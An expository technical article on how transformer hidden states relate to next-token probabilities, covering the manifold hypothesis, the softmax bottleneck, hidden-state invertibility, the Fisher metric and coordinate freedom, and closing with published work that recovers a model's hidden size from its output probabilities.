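# Hidden states of a language model as points on a manifold, and how they determine next-token probabilities

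## From prompt to probabilities, and what the manifold picture claims

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every unit of text that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that represents text as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, usually a few thousand long. Researchers call these vectors hidden states. Just as two numbers mark a point in a plane, 4,096 numbers mark a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so one can collect many hidden states and ask what shape they form. A common answer is that they lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. On this view, the inputs and the learned weights determine the surface's shape, and the probabilities for the next unit of text are a projection of the point on it. Some of this is true of any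 transformer by construction, some can be measured, and some depends on what a writer means by "manifold" or "projection".

### The forward pass

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives about a dozen lines of pseudocode for how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, turns a prompt such as "The meeting is on" into next-token probabilities. Later models mostly follow the same plan, with changes to the details.

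A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, word fragments and single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Here it produces four. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector of d numbers. GPT-2 adds to it a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position, so that the sum reflects word order. The result is four vectors, one per position.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which makes two additions to the vector at every position. This running vector is called the residual stream. The first addition comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The model computes a query from the normalized vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the normalized vector at each position up to and including the current one. It takes the dot product of the query with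 each key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weighted average of the values is the output of one attention head. Several heads run in parallel, and a learned matrix combines their outputs into one vector, which the model adds to the stream. Attention can therefore add information about "meeting" to the vector at "on". The second addition comes from a small feedforward network that works on each position separately.

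After the last layer comes a final normalization. The model subtracts the mean of the d entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts (many later models skip the mean and the shift). The result is the final hidden state, h. The unembedding matrix W has one row w_t for each vocabulary token t, and the dot product of that row with h is the token's logit, an unnormalized score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

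p(t) = exp(w_t · h) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model does this at every position, so the four-token prompt yields four distributions. The one at "The" covers the second token, and the one at "on" covers the token that the model is about to write.

Hidden states in the middle of the network have a different role from final ones. At each layer, a position can attend to the vectors that it and earlier positions hold on entry to that layer, so a middle state can affect predictions at later positions. The final hidden state is used only by the unembedding, so it affects only the next-token distribution at its own position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the next prediction depends only on the last position's state, and that earlier positions matter only through their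 influence on that state. Changing a middle state along some direction may therefore have no effect on the next token at its own position but still affect a prediction ten tokens later, while changing a final hidden state along a direction that W maps to zero affects no prediction at all.

### Typical sizes, and a toy model

The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with d ranging from 3,072 to 5,120 and the number of layers from 28 to 42. Vocabulary sizes vary more. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B has an even larger vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, but its d is only 2,560,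 according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). Given its unembedding matrix, which has about 636 million entries, the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state determine all 248,320 logits.

We can't draw a space with that many dimensions, but a model with d = 2 and four tokens uses the same arithmetic. Let the final hidden state be h = (0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
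|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.38 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.56 |
| C | (−2, 0) | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| D | (0, −2) | −1.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The logit of A is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the others are computed the same way. The exponentials sum to about 8.78, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the last column, which sum to slightly less than 1 because of rounding. Token B has the highest probability because its row is closest in direction to h.

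### Manifolds, and what has to vary

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space near each of its points, with the same dimension everywhere. The standard example is the circle of radius 1 centered at the origin of the plane, and the toy state lies on it, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The circle's ambient dimension, the number of coordinates in the surrounding space, is 2. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a short stretch of it looks like a line and one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. As the toy state makes a quarter turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the probability of A falls from 0.78 to 0.10 and that of B rises from 0.10 to 0.78, so the distributions along the way form a one-dimensional family.

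A linear subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane. The smallest one containing the circle is the whole plane, which has dimension 2, even though the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. The curve of points (x, x², x³, …, x^d) also has intrinsic dimension 1, but the smallest linear subspace containing it is the full d-dimensional space. A set can also have low dimension without being a manifold. A figure eight has dimension 1 almost everywhere, but it isn't a manifold because its crossing looks like an X, rather than a line, however far you zoom in.

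A fixed prompt gives exactly one vector per position and layer, because randomness enters only afterwards, when the system draws a token from the probabilities. A single vector is a point, which has no interesting shape, so describing hidden states as a manifold requires varying something. Researchers have varied at least four different things.

Many studies vary the prompt and record the state at its last position. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost surely give different last-position states, where "almost surely" means that the exceptions are weight settings that random initialization and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. There were no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. Each new prompt therefore adds a new point, but the points stay separate, because there is no prompt halfway between "on Monday" and "on Tuesday". *Rethinking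 Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) points out that all finite token strings can be numbered in a list, and so can the hidden states they produce. It concludes that the set of hidden states strictly has dimension zero, as does any set that can be listed this way. Digital images are discrete too, but the paper argues that their pixels approximate light, which varies continuously, while words don't approximate anything continuous.

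Other studies keep one prompt and vary the position within it. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the state at position 50 depends only on the first 50 tokens. The states within one prompt are therefore the last-position states of longer and longer beginnings of the same text. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 10 dimensions for the positions inside one prompt, while earlier work estimated about 40 for last positions across many prompts. Shuffling the words raises the within-prompt estimate and lowers the across-prompt one. A claim like "the hidden states have dimension 10" thus has no definite meaning without a statement of what varied.

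A third option is to vary one quantity in the text, such as the weekday in "The meeting is on Monday", and keep the rest as constant as possible. The hidden states then trace out a curve or surface called a feature manifold. Weekdays take only seven values, so the data are seven points or small clusters, and the researcher interpolates the curve through them.

Finally, an experimenter can change the input continuously, which text cannot do, for instance by sliding an input embedding from the vector for "Monday" to the vector for "Tuesday". Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with smooth activation functions, the last-position state is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, which is stronger than having derivatives of every order. The state therefore moves without jumps, in untrained and trained networks alike. Smooth dependence is still not enough for a manifold, since a smoothly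 moving point can trace a figure eight.

### Two meanings of "projection"

In linear algebra, a projection maps a space onto a smaller part of itself and discards the other directions. Projecting the toy model's plane onto the horizontal axis sends both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, 0), although the first state favours B and the second favours D. The term is also used more loosely for any map from the hidden state to the output.

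The step from hidden state to probabilities is loosely called a projection, but it need not discard any information. The unembedding maps a few thousand numbers to fifty thousand or more, so the output has enough dimensions to preserve the whole state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) gives a theorem that the final hidden state can be computed, up to a linear transformation, from the full list of probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a related result, that two different prompts almost surely produce different output distributions as well as different hidden states.

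*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) uses "projection" for the map that takes a state to its single most probable token. This map discards nearly all the information about the state. In the toy model, it sends every state within 45 degrees of the upward direction to B, however near the edge of that wedge the state lies. Mabrok describes such wedges as the cells of a Voronoi tessellation, which divides space by nearest landmark. The description is exact when the unembedding rows all have the same length and the logits have no added constants, as in the toy model. For example, the toy model's state (0.6, 0.8) is closer to B's row than to any other.

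### The picture as a hypothesis

Mabrok's paper also contains the most explicit statement of the manifold picture. Its Hypothesis 4.1 holds that for each layer there is a smooth manifold, in one piece and of bounded extent, with four properties:

- (a) it contains every hidden state that any input of any length can produce at that layer;
- (b) its intrinsic dimension is much smaller than d;
- (c) it sits smoothly in the d-dimensional space, without corners or self-crossings;
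- (d) at layer 0, before any processing, it contains the token embeddings.

Mabrok uses the Fisher metric to measure distance on the manifold. Under this metric, two nearby states are far apart when their next-token distributions differ a lot. In support of part (b), Mabrok estimates that the manifold has about 20 dimensions in six small models.

Read literally, the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy. Models accept prompts only up to some maximum length (1,024 tokens for GPT-2), so they can produce only finitely many states. A smooth closed curve that never crosses itself can be drawn through any finite set of points in two or more dimensions. Such a curve satisfies (a) to (d) with intrinsic dimension 1, whether the model is trained or has random weights. It would be extremely long and twisted, and would reveal nothing about language. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and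 Narayanan, 2013) addresses this problem for data in general by fixing the dimension, a maximum volume, a permitted error and a minimum reach in advance. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it, so a large reach rules out sharp bends and folds that almost touch. With these limits, a finite sample can be evidence against the hypothesis.

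It is too strong in another respect. Mabrok concedes that real states are unlikely to lie exactly on a smooth surface and might fall into separate pieces, for example one per language. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, uses a weaker version, in which all but a small fraction of the states lie within a small distance of a low-dimensional manifold. This version is closer to something measurable, but it needs limits on the manifold's volume and bending just as much as the exact version does.

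Two details of Mabrok's framework also conflict with published results. The framework treats each layer as a smooth, reversible map from one layer's manifold onto the next. Such a map preserves dimension, but the paper's own dimension estimates rise and then fall from layer to layer. The framework also allows the state to jump suddenly when a small change of input makes a different attention head dominate. The smoothness theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues rules out such jumps in a standard transformer, though the state can still change steeply. Jumps require other components, such as top-k gating, which Schulte and Rügamer list as a discontinuous operation. This gating sends a token through only a few of many sub-networks.

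Taken together with the account of the output, the picture comes apart into four claims that evidence can support or undermine separately:

1. The hidden states fill few dimensions compared with d.
2. They form a smooth manifold.
3. The next-token distribution is a projection of the hidden state.
4. The shape of the set matters to what the model computes.

States can occupy few dimensions without forming a manifold. For example, a plane and a line that pierces it have few dimensions, but together they are not a manifold at the point where they meet. The claim about few dimensions also has a weaker form, that the states have low intrinsic dimension, and a stronger form, that they lie in a flat subspace of few dimensions. The curve of powers above satisfies only the weaker form, because it spreads over every flat direction. The projection claim is true of every transformer in the loose sense.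 In the strict sense, it depends on how little W's output changes when the state moves in some directions.

The last claim is not among Mabrok's four properties, although it is the main reason the picture is interesting. Suppose the states for the seven weekdays lie on a circle. The model might do weekday arithmetic by moving around that circle. Or the circle might be a by-product of which words appear together in the training text, while later layers use only a few straight directions that happen to cut across it. Both cases produce the same plot of seven points. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to move the state, both along the circle and off it, and record how the output changes.

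## What can be proved about the step from hidden state to output

### The softmax bottleneck

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which is many times larger than d. The vector of V logits is the product Wh, the sum of the d columns of W, each weighted by one entry of h. The logits therefore lie in the linear subspace spanned by those columns, whatever the prompt and the training. In the smallest GPT-2, V is 50,257 and d is 768, so this subspace has at most 768 of the 50,257 dimensions.

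The log-probability of token t is log p(t) = w_t · h − log Z, where w_t · h is the token's logit and Z is the sum of the exponentials in the softmax. Because log Z is the same for every token, the log-probabilities span at most one dimension more than the logits. The log-probabilities therefore lie in a flat space, but taking exponentials bends it, so the probabilities themselves form a curved set.

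In the toy model, A and C always have opposite logits, as do B and D, so p(A)p(C) = p(B)p(D) for every hidden state. At h = (0.6, 0.8), both products are about 0.013. No hidden state can give A and C probability 0.4 each and B and D 0.1 each, because the products would be 0.16 and 0.01. Four probabilities that sum to one have three degrees of freedom, but the hidden state has only two, so it can't produce every distribution. By the same count, the log-probabilities of the smallest GPT-2 satisfy at least 50,256 − 768 = 49,488 independent equations.

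*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition under which a model cannot match a language's next-token probabilities. For N contexts, the true log-probabilities of the next token form a matrix A with N rows and V columns, and the model's hidden states form a matrix H with N rows and d columns. The model is right in every context exactly when HWᵀ, the matrix of logits, equals A up to a constant added to each row, since such constants don't affect the softmax. The rank of HWᵀ (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most d, and adding the constants changes the rank of A by at most one. So if d is smaller than rank(A) − 1, the model gives wrong probabilities in at least one context, however powerful the layers before the unembedding are.

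That A has such a high rank is a hypothesis, because nobody knows the true distribution. Yang and colleagues argue that if the rank were low, a few hundred basic patterns, added and subtracted, would generate the predictions for every context, and that linguistics offers no plausible candidates for these patterns. They built a model that avoids the limit by computing several softmax distributions from several states and averaging them. The logarithm of an average is not linear, so the rank bound no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This fits the hypothesis, although averaging changes more about a model than its rank. Hidden states at the time had a few hundred entries, against several thousand now, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in current models.

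Some tokens may also be unable to rank first. Suppose the toy model gets a fifth token, E, with row (0.5, 0.5), which is a weighted average of the other four rows, with weights of 0.375 on A and B and 0.125 on C and D. For every h, the logit of E is the same weighted average of the other logits, and an average never exceeds its largest term. E still has a positive probability, so it can be sampled, but it is never the most likely token. When the logits have no added constants, this happens to any token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

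Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that no hidden state can rank first. For each token, they first ran a quick search for a state that ranks it first. If that failed, they used a slower linear program that determines exactly whether such a state exists. They found affected tokens, all rare and noisy vocabulary entries, in 13 translation models and none of the language models. The full ordering of tokens is much more restricted than the choice of top token. With two-dimensional states and no added constants, four tokens can appear in at most 12 of their 24 possible orders, and the symmetric rows of the toy model allow only 8. Grivas and colleagues also cite a speech recognition system in which a low-rank output layer removed 30 to 50% of the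 parameters without raising the word error rate, so a limit on which distributions a model can express need not reduce accuracy much.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

The bottleneck still leaves the hidden state free to be anywhere in d dimensions. The final normalization takes away one of them. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common schemes, divides the vector x that leaves the last layer by the square root of its mean squared entry:

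r = x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The squared entries of r sum to d, so r lies on a sphere of radius √d. The final hidden state is h = γ ⊙ r + β, where γ holds the learned gains, β is the learned shift (zero in models without one) and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Scaling a sphere along the coordinate axes and shifting it produces an ellipsoid, and the linear map W turns that ellipsoid into another one in the space of logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, point out that this applies to virtually every widely used language model, and that the ellipsoid is specific enough to identify which model produced an output. The ellipsoid is also visible in the probabilities, because the log-probabilities minus their average equal the logits minus their average.

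In the toy model, the states (x, y) on the unit circle have logits (2x, 2y, −2x, −2y), which form a circle of radius 2.83 in a plane within four-dimensional space. Doubling the gain on the vertical coordinate would turn that circle into an ellipse. The argument holds only if no gain is zero and W sends no direction to zero. Otherwise the image is filled in, like the shadow of a hollow ball.

The surface of a sphere in d-dimensional space has dimension d − 1, and so does this ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues call it d-dimensional because they count the dimensions of the surrounding space. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean, which confines the vector to a flat set of dimension d − 1. The sphere within that set has dimension d − 2, so it is a circle when d = 3 and two points when d = 2.

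Real implementations add a small constant, often 0.00001, inside the square root to prevent division by zero. This makes r slightly shorter than √d and puts the points just inside the ellipsoid. If the mean squared entry of x is 1, the length falls short by five parts in a million. Finlayson and colleagues plotted these lengths for a one-million-parameter model with d = 64 and for a Llama 3 model with d = 4,096. Nearly all the lengths were close to the maximum in both models, and they clustered more tightly there in the larger one. The possible values of r fill the inside of a ball, but its surface very closely approximates where they actually fall.

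The final hidden states of a transformer thus lie, to within this tiny error, on a smooth manifold without corners or self-crossings. The architecture and weights completely determine this manifold. Hidden states for random text also lie on it, and a network with random weights has such a manifold too. Its dimension is 4,095 when d is 4,096, so its existence does not support the claim that hidden states fill few dimensions. Any low-dimensional structure that comes from language must be a much smaller set within the manifold.

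### Getting the state back from the probabilities

The softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so the probabilities can't reveal the overall level of the logits. They do reveal every difference between two logits, since log Z cancels:

log p(t) − log p(s) = (w_t − w_s) · h

Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for the unknown hidden state h, and d independent equations determine it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* proves this as a theorem. Subtracting a reference token's log-probability from those of d other tokens gives d numbers that are a linear transformation of h. Enough independent equations exist exactly when W still has rank d after centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row. The condition fails if moving h in some direction changes all logits equally, because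 the softmax probabilities then stay the same.

To four decimals, the toy probabilities of tokens A, B, C and D at h = (0.6, 0.8) are 0.3783, 0.5644, 0.0343 and 0.0230. With D as the reference token, the log-ratios for A and B are log(0.3783/0.0230) = 2.8 and log(0.5644/0.0230) = 3.2. Subtracting D's row of W from the rows for A and B gives (2, 2) and (0, 4). Solving 2h₁ + 2h₂ = 2.8 and 4h₂ = 3.2 then recovers h = (0.6, 0.8). Someone who doesn't know W has only the pair (2.8, 3.2), which is the result of applying an unknown linear map to h.

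Some tokens in real vocabularies have almost dependent rows, which makes some of the equations nearly useless. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* therefore uses d + 100 randomly chosen tokens instead of the first d. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, this replaces a list of 100,277 log-probabilities with about 4,600. The paper also tests indirectly whether the compression loses information, by training a second model to guess a hidden prompt from the compressed list for a single token. This model recovered 27.0% of the prompts exactly for Llama 2 and 24.3% for Llama 2 Chat, compared with 26.6% and 17.0% for an earlier system that used the full list.

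In exact arithmetic, the unembedding loses no information about the hidden state when the rank condition holds. In practice, rounding can hide state changes that move the logits only slightly, and the number of directions in which this happens has to be measured. Information is certainly lost at the next step, when the system chooses a single token. One choice out of 50,257 carries at most about 15.6 bits, while the 768 entries of the state take up 12,288 bits if each is a 16-bit number.

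### Regions of greedy choice

Greedy decoding chooses the token with the highest logit, so it chooses t at state h if (w_t − w_s) · h is positive for every other token s. Each of these V − 1 conditions holds on one side of a flat boundary through the state space, and the region of t is where they all hold. This region is convex, so if greedy decoding chooses t at two states, it also chooses t at every state on the straight line between them. If the logits have no added constants, the region is also a cone that starts at the origin, so doubling h makes the probabilities more extreme but doesn't change their ranking. Grivas and colleagues note that added constants can make some regions bounded, and then the length of the state matters as well as its direction.

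The same expression gives the distance to a boundary. At (0.6, 0.8), the logit of B exceeds that of A by 0.4, and the difference of their rows has length 2.83. Dividing 0.4 by 2.83 gives 0.14, the distance to the nearest state where A and B have equal logits, (0.7, 0.7).

The description of these regions as nearest-neighbour cells by Mabrok needs rows of equal length. Expanding the squared distance between a state and a row shows why:

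‖h − w_t‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_t · h + ‖w_t‖²

The first term is the same for all tokens. If all rows have the same length, the last term is also constant across tokens, so the token whose row is closest to the state has the highest logit. If the lengths differ, a token with a longer row can have the highest logit even when another token's row is closer. Suppose the row of A in the toy model were (4, 0) instead of (2, 0). The state (0.6, 0.8) would still be much closer to the row of B, at a distance of 1.34 against 3.49, but A would have the higher logit, 2.4 against 1.6. Mabrok mentions the equal-length condition when deriving the nearest-neighbour rule but omits it from the later definition of the regions. Equal lengths would also guarantee that every token can rank first, since the state w_t gives t a higher logit than any other token.

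### Different prompts, different states

All of this begins with a hidden state that is already there. The step before it, from prompt to state, is the subject of the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely have different last-position states. The theorem has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, and every layer has at least one attention head.
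- The activation functions are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, on all the data or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in the plane has no area. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, such a setting can be found by switching off the layers, which leaves the last token's embedding plus its position vector as the state. If they differ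 only before the last token, an attention head can be made to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state. Training doesn't change this, because the settings at which a gradient step can flatten a region of weights to zero volume themselves have no volume.

One can still build collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. All 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed satisfy the condition on activation functions.

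Models in use depart from the theorem's assumptions in two ways. The theorem covers only training by plain gradient descent, but most large models train with variants of an optimizer called Adam. The theorem also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. About 2^15,992 different prompts fit within GPT-2's length limit, but a state of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^12,288 values, so some prompts must share a final state.

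The theorem also gives no minimum distance between states, so evidence that they stay distinct in practice has to come from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, a mixed corpus and Python code, and compared the last-position states of all pairs, about five billion per model. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other. Then they took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared all the resulting states, more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in either test. Some of the closest pairs they inspected were code snippets that differ only in blank lines at the end.

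In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages in front of the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next token was always "dog".

| Model | Smallest distance, general prompts, first layer | Same, last layer | Smallest distance, "dog" prompts, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.620 | 6.227 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 1.274 | 3.494 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 9.020 | 18.913 |

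The "dog" prompts all lead to the same greedy choice, but their hidden states are well apart. Each state contains some information about its passage that is lost when the token is chosen.

If different prompts produce different hidden states, the prompt can in principle be recovered from the states. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2, with every token correct. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% with more search steps and more candidate tokens. Even when the search failed, the correct token was usually among the nearest candidates, so the errors seem to come from the search rather than from different prompts sharing a state. Both methods use the states at all positions and recover one token at a time. The theorem of Nikolaou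 and colleagues implies that the state at the last position is enough to recover the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for doing so to future work.

### Measuring distance by the change in output

A unit of distance in either model doesn't correspond to a fixed change in its output. So although the smallest distance in the table's middle column is almost 15 times larger for Phi-4-mini than for Llama, Phi-4-mini doesn't necessarily separate prompts 15 times better. The Fisher metric measures distance by how much the next-token probabilities change, and it has a simple formula for the final hidden state.

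Start from log p(t) = w_t · h − log Z. When h changes, log p(t) changes at the rate w_t − w̄, where w̄ = Σ_s p(s) w_s is the average row of W, weighted by probability. The Fisher matrix G is the probability-weighted average of the products of these rates:

G = Σ_t p(t) (w_t − w̄)(w_t − w̄)ᵀ = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here p is the list of probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Mabrok derives the same formula. For a small step δ, the squared Fisher length is δᵀGδ, which is the variance of the logit changes w_t · δ over tokens t drawn from the model's distribution. The length is therefore near zero if the step raises the logits of all likely tokens equally, and large if it raises some and lowers others.

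The squared length is also, up to a factor of one half, the KL divergence that the step causes. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It averages the difference of their log-probabilities and is zero when the distributions are equal. Inserting the softmax formula gives

KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δ}) = log Z(h + δ) − log Z(h) − w̄ · δ

The gradient of log Z at h is w̄, so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivatives of log Z at h are the entries of G, so the remainder is ½ δᵀGδ plus terms that shrink with the cube of the step size.

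At the toy state (0.6, 0.8), the direction along the circle is (−0.8, 0.6). A unit step in this direction lowers the logit of A by 1.6 and raises that of B by 1.2, and δᵀGδ is about 1.89. The radial direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a unit step in it raises the logits of A and B by 1.2 and 1.6. These two tokens have 94% of the probability and their logits rise by similar amounts, so δᵀGδ is only about 0.46. For steps of length 0.1, the formula gives KL divergences of 0.0095 along the circle and 0.0023 in the radial direction. The exact values are 0.0093 and 0.0021.

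The metric changes with the hidden state. For a unit step along the circle, δᵀGδ rises to 2 where A and B tie and falls to 0.84 where the state points straight at B. When one token has nearly all the probability, G is close to zero in every direction, so states that are far apart in ordinary distance can be almost identical under the Fisher metric. Mabrok therefore requires G to be positive along every direction within a manifold before using it as a distance there. Mabrok also calls it a semantic metric, but this is an overstatement because the metric ignores what the tokens mean. From the same starting probabilities, moving 10% from "big" to "large" counts as much as moving 10% from "yes" to "no".

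At an earlier layer, the metric G becomes JᵀGJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the earlier one. This metric measures only the effect on the next-token prediction at the same position, though the earlier state can also affect predictions at later positions.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the prediction on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments made small changes to the hidden state at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth and compared the measured KL divergence with the prediction, which had no adjustable scale. Over 99 cases, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224. Agreement is mathematically guaranteed for small enough steps, and the experiments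 show that steps large enough to measure are still small enough for the formula to work in real networks. Larger changes, including those made by steering methods that use this metric to choose a direction, need separate tests.

### The freedom to choose coordinates

Let D be any invertible d × d matrix. If we replace every final hidden state h by Dh, and W by WD⁻¹, the new logits are WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, so the logits and probabilities don't change. We can do the same at any layer by applying D to the state and undoing it before the next computation. The model still computes the same function, but D can stretch, squeeze or shear the set of hidden states.

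In the toy model, suppose we double the vertical coordinate of every state and halve that of every row, so that the rows of B and D become (0, 1) and (0, −1). This turns the circle of states into an ellipse without changing any output. The state (0.6, 0.8) was originally closer to (1, 0) than to (−0.6, 0.8), at distances of 0.89 and 1.2. After the change, those distances are 1.65 and 1.2, so it is closer to the second state.

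Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small image classifiers. All predictions stayed the same, but in a network for handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two states (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. In both networks, each state kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. Picozzi made similar changes to language models and compared pairs of models before and after the changes. Three common measures of similarity between hidden states fell steadily as the distortion grew, while the agreement between output distributions stayed constant to machine precision.

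The Fisher length of a step doesn't depend on the choice of D. Under the change, δ becomes Dδ and G becomes D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹, where D⁻ᵀ is the transpose of D⁻¹, and the matrices cancel in δᵀGδ. Properties that don't involve lengths or angles are also unchanged, such as the dimension of a set, whether it is a smooth manifold, whether a curve closes on itself, and whether points lie on a straight line or in a plane. So if the weekday states lie on a closed loop, they do so for every choice of D, but the loop may be a circle for one choice and an ellipse for another, and calling it a circle describes the model only in a particular set of coordinates.

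There are two reasons not to dismiss Euclidean distance altogether. One is that the architecture itself allows much less freedom than this argument does. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, from 2026, makes the point for 

a complete transformer layer. As that paper explains, LayerNorm, added constants and the activation functions stop the layer from being unchanged under an arbitrary D. If nobody may insert extra matrices, the remaining freedom in models with RMSNorm consists of rotations and reflections. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, uses the fact that RMSNorm commutes with such changes, so that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the model exactly the same. Rotations and reflections preserve all Euclidean distances and angles. The final hidden state has more freedom, because the learned gains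 come after the normalization. The vertical stretch in the toy model amounts to nothing more than a different gain.

The other reason is empirical. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure unaffected by any invertible map disregards the scale of directions, even though Euclidean distances between examples depend mostly on the directions of largest variation and are similar across separately trained networks. Such a measure also gives the same score to every representation with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Picozzi's comparison of ten language models provides further evidence. The mean rank correlation between models in how close contexts are to each other was 0.88 for output distributions and 0.62 for mid-layer states. If the coordinates learned in training were arbitrary, the mid-layer correlation should be much lower.

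Euclidean distance is therefore evidence about the coordinates that training tends to produce, and using it as evidence about what a model computes requires a separate argument. This matters even for properties that D cannot change, such as the true dimension of a set, because many methods estimate dimension from distances between nearest neighbours in a finite sample, and D changes those distances.

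## What output probabilities alone reveal

### Counting dimensions from outside

Evidence from next-token probabilities alone doesn't depend on which coordinates describe the hidden states, because changing the coordinates doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers can also collect this evidence from commercial models whose weights are secret. In 2024, two groups used it to measure hidden-state dimensions that companies had not published.

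In the toy model, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the logits (2, 0, −2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, −2). The logits at (0.6, 0.8) are 0.6 times the first list plus 0.8 times the second, and the logits of every other state are also a weighted sum of these two lists. Someone who collected outputs for many prompts would find only two independent lists among them and could conclude that d is 2 without seeing a hidden state. Log-probabilities work as well as logits once each list's average is subtracted from its entries.

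Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent many random prompts to a model, stacked the outputs into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread along each independent direction. In exact arithmetic, every singular value after the d-th is zero. Rounding errors make these values small instead, so the method looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On open models, where the answer is known, it was almost exact:

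| Model | Hidden size d | Size recovered from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Carlini and colleagues attribute the one larger gap to GPT-2 Small itself, which effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

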